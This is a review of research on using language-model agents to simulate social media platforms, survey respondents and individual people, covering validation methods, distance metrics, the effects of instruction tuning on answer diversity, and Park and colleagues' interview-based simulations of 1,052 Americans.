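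Yang and colleagues tested OASIS on 198 real cases of posts spreading on Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users, and report that the simulation reproduced the trends. They also reproduced the herd effect, in which early likes or dislikes sway later ones, and found it stronger among agents than among people. Other experiments used up to tens of thousands of agents, and larger groups produced more varied and helpful opinions. But the comparison with real cases involved hundreds of agents, so it gives little evidence of how accurate a million-agent simulation would be.

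A simulated population also needs the right mix of people. Yang and colleagues generate large numbers of users by treating age, personality and profession as independent, which can produce unlikely combinations such as a 19-year-old judge. *HAG* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model to estimate which combinations of traits are common among people interested in a topic. It then looks for matching respondents in the World Values Survey and invents people only where it finds too few. The test of the result is partly circular, because the "real" population used for comparison is a language model's guess based on people's posts. The paper reports 92 per cent consistency in a sample of these guesses checked by hand.

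### Putting more news in the feed

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) used OASIS to compare ways of getting people to engage with reliable news. They created 15,000 agents, each with a name, age, gender and level of education, and kept the 13,835 that took at least one action. In each of 20 steps, an agent received 40 real tweets. GPT-4o-mini decided in a single call which ones the agent would like, repost or comment on, and whom it would follow. Each agent remembered only the last five steps.

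With an ordinary feed, agents engaged with news 0.027 times per step. Replacing two random posts with news raised this rate to 0.227, and replacing four raised it to 0.363. With two news posts under celebrities' names, the rate was 0.347. Putting two news posts in the first and third positions raised it the most, to 1.618.

Li and colleagues compared the effect of adding news to their simulated feed with the effect in a YouTube field experiment, which a different Yu and colleagues published in 2024. They divided the increase in news's share of engagement by the increase in its share of the feed. The ratio was 1.36 (16.29 ÷ 11.99) for the real users, 1.33 for agents who saw two extra news posts, and 1.11 for agents who saw four. This is encouraging, although the YouTube experiment measured which videos people watched and the simulation measured likes, comments, reposts and follows.

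The effect of position has no such support. Agents with an ordinary feed gave 70 per cent of their engagement to the first three of the 40 posts, whether or not those posts were news. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas the model receives the whole feed as one long prompt. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of this effect.

These agents also hardly form a society, because their feeds are random samples of existing tweets and lack the feedback loops of a real platform. Adding thousands more agents would give a more precise average for agents of this kind, but wouldn't show how users influence one another.

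### Trying to fix a simulated social network

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform where users influence one another. They based 500 agents on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a survey that records people's party, income, religion and other traits. A language model added occupations and more detailed hobbies.

A run has 10,000 steps. In each step, the software picks one user at random, so users get an average of about 20 turns each. The chosen user can write a post about one of ten news headlines, repost something or follow someone. Its timeline shows five posts from accounts it follows and five from strangers. Popular posts from strangers are more likely to appear. Larooij and Törnberg ran each version of the platform five times with GPT-4o-mini.

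Even without any special provocation, the platform developed three familiar problems. The first was segregation by party, which they measured with the E–I index:

E–I = (follows across groups − follows within groups) ÷ all follows

The average was −0.84, so about 92 per cent of follows stayed within a group. Attention was also very unequal, with a tenth of users receiving 75 to 80 per cent of all follows. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation.

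They then tried six changes, deliberately making them more extreme than a commercial platform would accept.

| Change | Followers of the most-followed user | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | – |
| Show strangers' posts newest first | 56 | Much more equal attention, but a larger advantage for partisan users |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Somewhat more equal attention |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
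| Favour posts that score highly for empathy and reasoning | 168 | Slightly less segregation, a smaller advantage for partisan users, slightly less equal attention overall |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting, little other change |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the basic design of social media. Users discover accounts through reposts and follow some of those accounts, which shapes what they see and repost next.

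They also write that the problems arise without recommendation algorithms, but half of each timeline on their platform favoured popular posts. When they removed that preference, the Gini coefficient for followers, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for complete inequality, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. The algorithm was responsible for much of the inequality. Their conclusion is better supported for segregation by party, which did not fall.

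The experiment also shows why repeated runs matter. Favouring empathetic posts improved the average E–I index to −0.74, but one of the five runs of the unchanged platform also scored −0.74. Someone who ran each version only once could easily have missed the difference.

### Why a society is harder to check than an answer

Researchers can compare an agent's survey answer with that of the person it simulates. For a simulated society, they often have only a general pattern to compare it with, and many different processes can produce the same pattern.

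A simulation can reproduce a social pattern without identifying its cause. The classic example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which people move house if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. This rule is enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods, but discriminatory lending and other policies that the model leaves out are also enough. Similarly, the herd effect in OASIS may occur because agents copy earlier votes or because the ranking formula hides posts that received an early downvote. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to keep a post's visibility fixed.

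Small errors can also grow as agents respond to one another. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. All the agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff.

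When Ye and colleagues wrote this persona as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, cooperation fell by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2. The gap was about as large with Claude Haiku 4.5, but it was 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 point with DeepSeek V3.2, so a test on DeepSeek alone would have missed the effect of the format.

Not every detail has such an effect, and it is hard to predict which ones will. Ye and colleagues also simulated 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation. Showing each agent ten posts instead of five raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54 to 57 per cent, whereas changing how much the agents remembered made no significant difference.

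A simulated social pattern may come from research papers in the model's training text, a problem Larooij and Törnberg call data leakage. Smallville's party may similarly have owed something to stories about Valentine's Day. Yang and colleagues used OASIS to try to replicate studies that were already public, including a 2013 study of the herd effect and a 2018 study of how information spreads. Larooij and Törnberg's own simulated platform could have the same problem, since many texts describe partisans who follow their own side. Testing a model on an unprecedented situation would reduce the risk, but Larooij and Törnberg point out that models become more erratic in unfamiliar settings.

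### The critics and the reply

In their review of 35 simulations, Larooij and Törnberg found that 15 had only subjective validation, such as raters' impressions or a loose resemblance to known social patterns. Some researchers used a language model to judge the output. Most studies relied on a single run. Project Sid placed agents in the game *Minecraft*, where they took up specialized roles and spread religious beliefs. It supported its claims by pointing to a general similarity to human behaviour, without a rigorous benchmark. One person classified all 35 papers, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

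A simulation can be trustworthy because its makers have carefully fitted it to data, or because it is so simple that anyone can see why the outcome follows, as with Schelling's model. Larooij and Törnberg's more basic objection is that simulations with language models are hard to fit and too opaque to explain much, so at present they seem to offer neither empirical findings nor theory.

Part of this criticism also applies to their own experiment. They justify the unchanged platform by noting that it reproduces well-known problems, but in their review they consider this kind of test mostly subjective and at serious risk of leakage. However, they repeated their runs, found the same general patterns with two other models, and described the results as a starting point for further research.

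Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) respond to such doubts in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, arguing that the remaining problems are tractable and that researchers can already use these simulations for pilot and exploratory studies. Larooij and Törnberg largely accept exploratory use and suggest that the method may be most productive for developing early ideas. The two sides disagree more about how soon researchers can use it for other purposes.

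*Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) is an example of exploratory simulation. It based 3,200 agents on Canadian respondents to an international survey of adult skills and had them rate 20 policies from Canada's AI strategy. The agents supported the policy in 99.5 per cent of ratings. That much agreement would be unusual among real Canadians, and *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists a lack of behavioural diversity among the concerns about such agents.

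Das and colleagues say that they do not estimate public opinion. Their more useful result is that agents based on people who had never used a digital device supported the policies but rarely expected to benefit. Only 12.3 per cent of these agents' ratings of personal benefit were in the upper half of the scale, compared with 63.4 per cent for agents with higher technology use. The government could ask real people about this before it spends money on training.

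### What would count as validation

Ye and colleagues propose that stronger claims should require stronger tests. Researchers who use a simulation to generate hypotheses should at least show that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, one random run or one model. Causal claims should require wider checks of the design, and policy advice should require the most extensive testing. Larooij and Törnberg add that the evidence should come from human data and concern the behaviour the simulation is meant to explain. For instance, realistic prose is weak evidence that a simulated feed has the right effect on whom people follow.

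Researchers have so far supplied parts of this evidence. Yang and colleagues compared simulated spreading with records of real spreading. Li and colleagues compared the simulated effect of an intervention with its effect in a human experiment, but only for one of their three methods and with one model. Ye and colleagues ran each condition 30 times and tested four models, but they measured how stable simulations are rather than how closely simulations match people.

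Li and colleagues suggest a stronger test, in which researchers publish a simulation's prediction before running the experiment with people. Their result for celebrity names would be a good candidate because they know of no directly comparable human study, so the answer is unlikely to be in the model's training data.

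## Base and instruction-tuned models as stand-ins for human opinion

A simulated society can only be as varied as the answers its language model produces. If a thousand agents with different biographies nearly all answer a question the same way, adding another thousand won't make the society more varied. Researchers have therefore asked whether base models or instruction-tuned models better reproduce the range of human views. Which type does better depends on how much people disagree about the question, and on whether the model answers as one person or estimates how a whole group would answer.

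### Silicon samples

The idea of "silicon sampling" comes from *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), who used GPT-3, a base model, in place of American survey respondents. They argue that GPT-3 has many biases, for and against various groups, rather than the single defect that people usually want to remove. They also argue that the right prompt can bring out the biases of a particular group. They use the term *algorithmic fidelity* for how accurately a model reproduces the patterns linking ideas, attitudes and social background in human groups.

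Argyle and colleagues propose four criteria for algorithmic fidelity. People must be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and readers must be able to infer from an answer what sort of person the model was simulating. The answers must also follow naturally from the prompt, and the relationships among them, such as between churchgoing and voting, must match those in human data. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical threshold for passing.

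Silicon sampling deals with a separate problem, which is that people who write on the internet aren't a representative sample of voters. In simplified form:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

Here V is a vote, B is a person's background, and the sum runs over all backgrounds. Without a background in the prompt, the model implicitly supplies both terms on the right. Argyle and colleagues took the backgrounds from real survey participants, so GPT-3 had to supply only P(V | B), the chance of a vote given a background. Using real backgrounds corrects the mix of people but not the model's mistakes about how people with a given background vote.

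In the first study, the researchers gave GPT-3 a short first-person description of someone's politics and background and had it list four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. They mixed these lists with human ones and showed them to 2,873 people, who thought a human had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's. The judges also guessed the writer's party, and were right for 60.1 per cent of the human lists and 52.8 per cent of GPT-3's, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance.

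The second study used GPT-3 to predict votes in three presidential elections. Each prompt gave up to ten facts about a participant in the American National Election Studies and ended with words such as "In 2016, I voted for". The researchers took the candidate's name to which GPT-3 gave the higher probability as the predicted vote. The prediction matched the person's reported vote 85 per cent of the time for 2012, 87 per cent for 2016 and 89 per cent for 2020, even though the 2020 election took place after GPT-3's training text ended in 2019.

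Many of these votes were easy to predict because the prompt included the person's party. Agreement was 97 per cent for strong partisans but only 53 to 62 per cent for independents who leaned towards neither party. The figures also count a predicted 51 per cent chance of voting for Trump the same as a 99 per cent chance. They are therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-3 reproduces disagreement among people with the same background.

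In the third study, researchers gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's survey answers and had it predict the twelfth. They measured how strongly pairs of answers were associated using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The human and simulated values differed by only 0.026 on average, although errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this average. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) re-examines this study to see whether its conclusions depend on choices such as the model, the temperature setting (which controls randomness) and the amount of demographic detail.

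### A distance between two sets of answers

To test the range of views, researchers need to compare whole distributions of answers. A simple measure is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of people who choose option k and qₖ is the model's share. The distance is the fraction of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

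Suppose a question has five options, from "far too little" to "far too much", and a model picks the middle one 94 per cent of the time. The invented figures below compare the model with people who are divided and with people who mostly agree.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 | Distance from the model | Distance from an even guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided people | 10% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 10% | 0.64 | 0.20 |
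| People who mostly agree | 2% | 4% | 88% | 4% | 2% | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| Model | 1% | 2% | 94% | 2% | 1% | – | – |

For the divided people, the distance is ½ × (0.09 + 0.23 + 0.64 + 0.23 + 0.09) = 0.64. The model correctly identifies their most popular answer, but an even guess of 20 per cent for each option comes much closer to their distribution of answers. When people mostly agree, the same model is almost perfect and the even guess is far off.

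Total variation distance ignores the order of the options, so moving an answer from "far too little" to "too little" counts as much as moving it to "far too much". The Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps each answer has to move. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) converts this distance into a score by dividing it by the largest possible distance and subtracting the result from 1. On the divided question, the model that nearly always picks the middle would score about 0.80 and the even guess about 0.93, so scores of 0.7 or 0.8 are less impressive than they sound.

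### What changed after human feedback

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each option. Some were base models, and others had further training with human feedback. The table shows how well two of the OpenAI models matched various groups.

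| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (trained with human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model, davinci, matched moderates and people with low incomes best. The model tuned with human feedback was closer to liberals and people with high incomes, but it matched even these groups less well than davinci did.

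This happened because text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99 per cent of the probability to a single option. For example, it gave more than 99 per cent probability to approving of Joe Biden, although many real Democrats did not approve of him. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates, without the disagreement within each group. This is an extreme case of variance compression, the tendency of simulated answers to vary less than real people's.

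Telling the models which group to imitate helped only modestly. Santurkar and colleagues tried this with 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Most models' answers moved closer to the opinions of the group in the prompt, but the models still represented some groups better than others.

The two OpenAI models may differ in more than the feedback, so feedback may not explain the whole gap between their scores. Tuning also doesn't always cause a large drop. AI21's tuned model scored 0.804 with moderates, almost the same as its untuned counterpart's 0.810.

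### Why tuning concentrates probability

Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer answer A and 45 per cent prefer answer B. A model that always gives A matches a rater's preference 55 per cent of the time, while a model that gives A 55 per cent of the time and B 45 per cent of the time matches it only 50.5 per cent of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). Training that rewards the preferred answer therefore pushes the model towards always giving A, even though opinion is almost evenly split.

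Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the best compromise is then

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. If A and B start out equally likely, A's reward is higher by 0.5 and β is 0.1, A ends up e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as B. The penalty prevents complete certainty, but a slight preference has still nearly eliminated the other answer.

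Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) explain in *SimBench* that pre-training, by contrast, encourages a model to give some probability to everything people actually write, including minority views.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, traced the change through the training of OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from every stage. They asked each version to choose among options with stated probabilities, such as 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, and repeated each request 200 times. The average distance between the model's choices and the stated probabilities was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning.

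More training does not always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on text other than instructions did about as well as its base model, with distances of 0.17 and 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.54. Training on human preferences does not fully explain the increase either. Mistral's distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45, although its developers describe only training on example answers. Such examples usually pair a request with one good reply, which may also teach a model to settle on a single answer.

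A researcher might hope to restore the variety by raising the model's temperature. At temperature T, the probabilities of two options have the ratio

p(A) ÷ p(B) = e^(g ÷ T)

where g is the gap between the model's raw scores for them. Jang and colleagues found gaps of more than 14 in GPT-4o for some of these tasks. At the normal temperature of 1, that makes A about 1.2 million times as likely as B, and even at OpenAI's maximum of 2 the ratio is about 1,100 to one. Getting 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B would take a temperature of about 17.

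### The case against base models

The spread in a base model's answers doesn't necessarily reflect human disagreement. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They found that the order and labels of the options strongly affected the answers. All the models showed "A-bias", a tendency to choose whichever option was labeled A. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women.

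To remove this effect, the researchers repeated each question with the options in different orders and averaged the results. The base models then gave every option almost equal probability, whatever the question. For example, most people answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months, but the base models still split their probability about equally between yes and no.

The instruction-tuned models had a similar bias toward option A. After the same correction, their answers were less evenly spread across the options, but usually no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, yet its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

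This suggests another explanation for the pattern in OpinionQA. A model that spreads its probability evenly will seem to represent whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. Moderates and people with low incomes, the groups that davinci matched best, have some of the most evenly spread answers in the Pew polls. Santurkar and colleagues found that all the models poorly represented people over 65 and widowed people, whose answers are among the least evenly spread. The models' scores may therefore depend more on how evenly each group's answers are spread than on whose opinions the models learned.

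The result doesn't refute Argyle and colleagues' studies, because the main test gave the models no description of the person answering. A model that isn't told someone's sex can reasonably give each option 50 per cent. In the voting study, GPT-3 received a backstory and completed a sentence with a candidate's name, so A-bias could not affect its answers in the same way. But the census test does show that varied answers are weak evidence of fidelity unless the variation depends on the question.

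### Where tuning helps and where it hurts

SimBench, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, covers many more kinds of question. It combines 20 sets of human data, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, personality tests and choices between gambles, and tests 45 models. Its score measures how much better a model does than an even guess:

S = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people ÷ even guess's distance from people)

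A perfect match scores 100 and an even guess scores 0. In the five-option example above, the model that nearly always picks the middle would score 91 when people mostly agree and −220 when they are divided. (SimBench averages the lower distance over a whole data set, so that a nearly even human distribution doesn't produce enormous scores.)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 at 34.6. No base model scored above 15.9, and ten models, some base and some instruction-tuned, did worse than a uniform guess. Among models with more than about 10 billion parameters, instruction-tuned versions generally beat their base versions, which seems to contradict the results from OpinionQA.

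Whether tuning helps depends partly on how much people disagree. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement with normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly spread. In the example above, it is about 0.33 for the people who mostly agree and 0.94 for those who are divided. Across 13 pairs of models, tuning raised the models' scores by up to 40 points when people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement increased and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which the base models were better.

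Another part of the explanation is that SimBench tests the two kinds of model differently. Hu and colleagues measured the probability that base models gave to each option's letter, but they asked instruction-tuned models to state what percentage of a group would choose each option. When they used letter probabilities for tuned models too, every model they tried did much worse, and many scored far below zero. SimBench therefore shows that tuned models are often better at estimating a group's answers, but it doesn't show that they are better at answering as members of the group.

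The tuned models had weaknesses even at estimating. They estimated stated attitudes better than choices in risky gambles or moral dilemmas. On questions about manipulating other people, belief in conspiracy theories and which jokes are funny, the best models often did worse than simply guessing that answers were split evenly among the options. Hu and colleagues suspect that training a model to be a well-behaved assistant makes it worse at simulating people with such attitudes.

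The leading models also did worse at estimating a specific group's answers than the general population's. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they are, at about 10 points, and smallest for groups defined by gender, at about 1 point. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so the drop on typical questions may be smaller.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower when it reasoned before answering, perhaps because people often answer such questions without much deliberation.

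### One person's answer or a whole group's

Jang and colleagues compared having GPT-4o answer survey questions with having it estimate how people would answer them, using 100 questions from OpinionQA. When the model answered each question as 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party, the average distance from the real answers was 0.46. The distance fell to 0.22 when they asked the model once, with no personas, what share of people would choose each option.

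The personas failed because their answers hardly varied. The researchers repeated some questions 50 times with the same persona, and in 57 per cent of cases GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. Giving the personas the characteristics of the people who had answered each question made no significant difference.

An agent that simulates one person should usually repeat its answers, because real people usually repeat theirs. But six demographic facts describe thousands of people who disagree with one another, and a persona that always gives the most likely answer hides their disagreement. The problem should be smaller when the prompt contains more of what distinguishes one person from another.

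Asking a model what percentage of people hold each opinion isn't enough to simulate a town or forum, where each agent has to say something. A program could ask for the percentages among people like a given agent and use them to draw that agent's answer at random. But if it drew each answer separately, the same agent might support a policy in one answer and oppose it in the next. The sample would fail Argyle and colleagues' fourth criterion, that answers should correlate with each other as they do in real people.

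Another solution, from Jang and colleagues, exploits the model's sensitivity to how a question is presented. Their software randomly varies the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra calls to the model. The added variation was more than noise, because the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans also became more like the real one. Asking for percentages still gives much better results.

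### Longer backstories and different answer formats

Anthology, a method that Suhong Moon and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the base model but gives it a much longer description of each person. A model writes many life stories in reply to an open request such as "Tell me about yourself". The researchers match these stories to the demographics of real survey respondents and put a whole story before the survey questions. Two people of the same age, race and income can then have different stories and give different answers. Moon and colleagues reported that this method matched Pew surveys more closely than short descriptions did. However, the stories are invented, so they add variety but no facts about the respondents.

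*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes another method, Semantic Similarity Rating, in which a model replies in its own words. The method then compares the reply with a reference statement for each point on the answer scale, using embeddings, the numerical representations of meaning that Smallville used to find relevant memories. A lukewarm reply can therefore count partly towards several points on the scale. PyMC Labs developed the method with the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, its rankings of products by people's intention to buy them were about 90 per cent as reliable as those from repeated human surveys. Ranking such products is easier than reproducing political disagreement, but the method also produced realistic spreads of answers.

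### Training on human answers

Researchers can also train a model to predict what people do instead of what raters prefer. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 trained on Psych-101, a large collection of results from psychology experiments. It scored 8.5 on SimBench, most of which differs from those experiments. Its base model scored 1.2, and the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 scored 16.6.

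Centaur thus improved on its base model, but not as much as ordinary tuning did. Hu and colleagues argue that ordinary tuning helps a model follow the request, while Centaur keeps the base model's ability to represent disagreement. Among models with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, Minitaur, the smaller version of Centaur, did best, scoring 14.5 against 4.1 for the base model and about zero for the instruction-tuned one. SimBench used the probabilities that Centaur and Minitaur assigned to answer letters but asked the instruction-tuned models for percentages, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training.

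Other projects train models directly on surveys and social experiments. Imam (2026) summarizes two of them in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*. Cao and colleagues (2025) trained models to match their first-token answer probabilities to the shares of people in different countries who chose each option. This directly targets the spread of answers that ordinary tuning removes. Kolluri and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Joon Sung Park, trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from social-science experiments. The models' predicted distributions for unseen studies were 26 per cent closer to the human ones than those of the model they started from.

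Imam's own model was trained on more than 12 million published results showing how groups in about 40 European countries answered survey questions. It takes the national result for a question and predicts how the answers of a group, such as young women, differ from it. This doesn't require interviews or individual records, but it also means the model can't simulate a particular person.

### Tests of current models

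Most of the models in these studies are old, so their scores do not measure what the latest systems can do. GPT-3 dates from 2020, text-davinci-003 from 2022, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in SimBench, from early 2025.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with a quick method of silicon sampling and a slower one that used more computing power. The quick method was at least as accurate, but both methods produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human ones. This is consistent with SimBench's finding that extra reasoning doesn't help.

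Imam compared his model, which had trained on millions of survey results, with two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. He gave all three the national result. On recent opinion surveys of the kind his model had trained on, all three were about equally accurate, with total variation distances of about 0.06. On questions with new wording, the Claude models were more accurate, with distances of 0.037 for Opus 5 and 0.033 for Opus 5.5, compared with 0.047 for Imam's model.

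These distances are much smaller than those in SimBench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.19, but the task was much easier. Most groups answer roughly as their country does, so a model that receives the national result starts close to the right answer. Imam sells a product based on his model. He also does not disclose his data sources or training details, so others can't reproduce the result exactly.

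Another 2026 experiment, cited in *Answering the persona, not the person*, shows that country matters. It compared simulated and real national averages on the European Social Survey. Adding the respondent's country to the prompt raised the median correlation between them from −0.03 to 0.52. Without the country, the other details about respondents gave the model almost no information about how nations differ.

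Imam's test also leaves open how the newest models behave when they simulate individuals. In it, the Claude models estimated percentages, the task at which instruction-tuned models do best. A model can accurately estimate that 30 per cent of a group opposes a policy, yet produce hardly any opponents when it plays a thousand members of that group.

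## Simulating 1,052 real people

A few demographic facts leave out most of what distinguishes one person from another, so Park's group collected far more information about each person and tested how much it improved the simulations.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) first published this study as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, using GPT-4o to simulate the participants. In 2026 they reran it with Claude Opus 5.5, added new comparisons and retitled the paper *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The first version became known for its figure of 85 per cent, which the revision makes much easier to evaluate.

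### The AI interviewer

A survey firm recruited American adults to match national quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. By the firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first round in the summer of 2024, and 1,052 of them also finished the second, about two weeks later. They were more Democratic than the quotas called for, and only 2.3 per cent had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6 per cent.

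Each participant first talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer called Isabella, like the cafe worker in Smallville. The interviewer's 99 scripted questions came from the American Voices Project, which interviews Americans in depth about their lives. Park and colleagues used another group's script so that they couldn't, even by accident, pick questions that would help with their own tests. The interview opened with about ten minutes on the participant's life story, and later questions covered family, health, policing, politics and last month's bills.

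One program read each question aloud, another transcribed the reply, and GPT-4o decided whether to ask a follow-up or move on, within a time limit for each question. If someone mentioned growing up in New Hampshire and loving nature there, GPT-4o might ask about their favourite trails, but an answer like "I am a dentist" needed no follow-up. To keep the prompts short, the software gave GPT-4o only the latest part of the transcript and a set of running notes about the person, an idea taken from reflection in Smallville. The interviewer asked an average of 82 follow-up questions per interview.

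Before the main study, the researchers compared 25 pilot interviews conducted by the software with 10 conducted by people. Simulations based on the two sets of transcripts predicted survey answers equally well, though the comparison was small.

After the interview, participants answered 177 multiple-choice questions and six numerical ones from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' lives and attitudes. They also filled in a 44-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

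### How the model answers for someone

In the revised study, a simulated person is a single prompt. It contains information about the participant, up to four questions with their answer options, and an instruction to answer exactly as this person would. Park and colleagues compared five kinds of information:

- **Demographics:** a few sentences giving the person's ideology, party, race, gender and age.
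- **Persona:** a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves.
- **Survey:** the person's answers to other GSS and personality questions.
- **Interview:** the full transcript.
- **Combined:** the survey answers and the transcript.

The software withholds the answers that the model has to predict. For a GSS question, it removes that question from the survey data. For a personality test item, it removes every item about the same trait, because whether someone rates themselves as talkative is a strong clue to whether they are reserved.

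The interview was harder to separate from the test because some of its questions overlap with those in the GSS. Both ask, for example, whether the participant's mother worked for pay for at least a year while they were growing up. Park and colleagues screened all 54,694 pairs of GSS and interview questions for overlap and dropped 27 GSS questions, which left 150. With Opus 5.5, interview simulations match 72.4 per cent of answers on all 177 questions and 69.4 per cent on the remaining 150.

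The survey data still include answers to questions similar to the target questions. For example, a model predicting someone's view of sex before marriage is given their view of sex between teenagers. This is a fair test of what a survey can add, but answers on a subject the survey didn't cover would be harder to predict.

### The first version and its headline

The 2024 version needed more software around the model. GPT-4o read each transcript as four experts (a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer) and wrote up to 20 notes in each role. For instance, the political scientist's notes on one Republican recorded that he supported abortion rights and legal marijuana. For each question, the model picked the most suitable expert, and the software added that expert's notes to the transcript. GPT-4o then reasoned about every answer option before choosing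 one.

The revision leaves out these expert reflections because they made no difference with Opus 5.5. Longer reasoning made no difference either. Reflection had clearly made characters more believable in Smallville, but here the whole transcript is already in the prompt, and the newer model can apparently draw conclusions from it without the reflections.

The first version's 85 per cent is a normalized accuracy on the GSS, measured relative to people's own consistency. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief by the researchers, presents this figure to policymakers but adds that such systems cannot yet be used reliably.

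Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) also reports correlations of 80 per cent for personality and 66 per cent for the economic games. These figures, too, are relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, and the raw correlations were 0.77 and 0.51.

Without the 27 overlapping questions, the score falls from 85 to 83 per cent. On the question about the participant's mother, the GPT-4o simulations scored 105 per cent, which means they matched the participants' first answers more often than the participants' own later answers did.

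### What a normalized score has to beat

The larger problem with normalized accuracy is that a very crude method also scores well. Suppose that we ignore everything about the individual and always give the sample's commonest answer. On the 150 questions, this is right 59.3 per cent of the time, and participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their own answers, so the crude method's normalized accuracy is

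59.3 ÷ 79.5 ≈ 0.75.

A score of 83 per cent therefore sounds much better than it is, because a method that knows nothing about anyone gets 75. A fairer measure is how far a simulation moves from the crude method towards people's own consistency:

progress = (accuracy − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3)

The table applies this formula to the published accuracies. Each normalized value is the average of the participants' individual ratios, so it can differ slightly from the ratio of the overall averages.

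| Information in the prompt | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, Opus 5.5 | Normalized accuracy, Opus 5.5 | Progress, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% | 60.4% | 0.77 | 5% |
| Persona | 56.2% | 59.7% | 0.76 | 2% |
| Survey | 64.9% | 69.3% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Combined | 68.3% | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |

By this measure, the GPT-4o interview simulations behind the original headline result achieved only 31 per cent of the possible improvement. The GPT-4o demographic simulations they were compared with in 2024 were a weak baseline, since they did worse than always giving the most common answer.

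The new results are considerably better. Interviews and surveys each take Opus 5.5 about half the way, and together they take it two thirds of the way. The improvement over demographics is far too large to be chance in a sample of this size.

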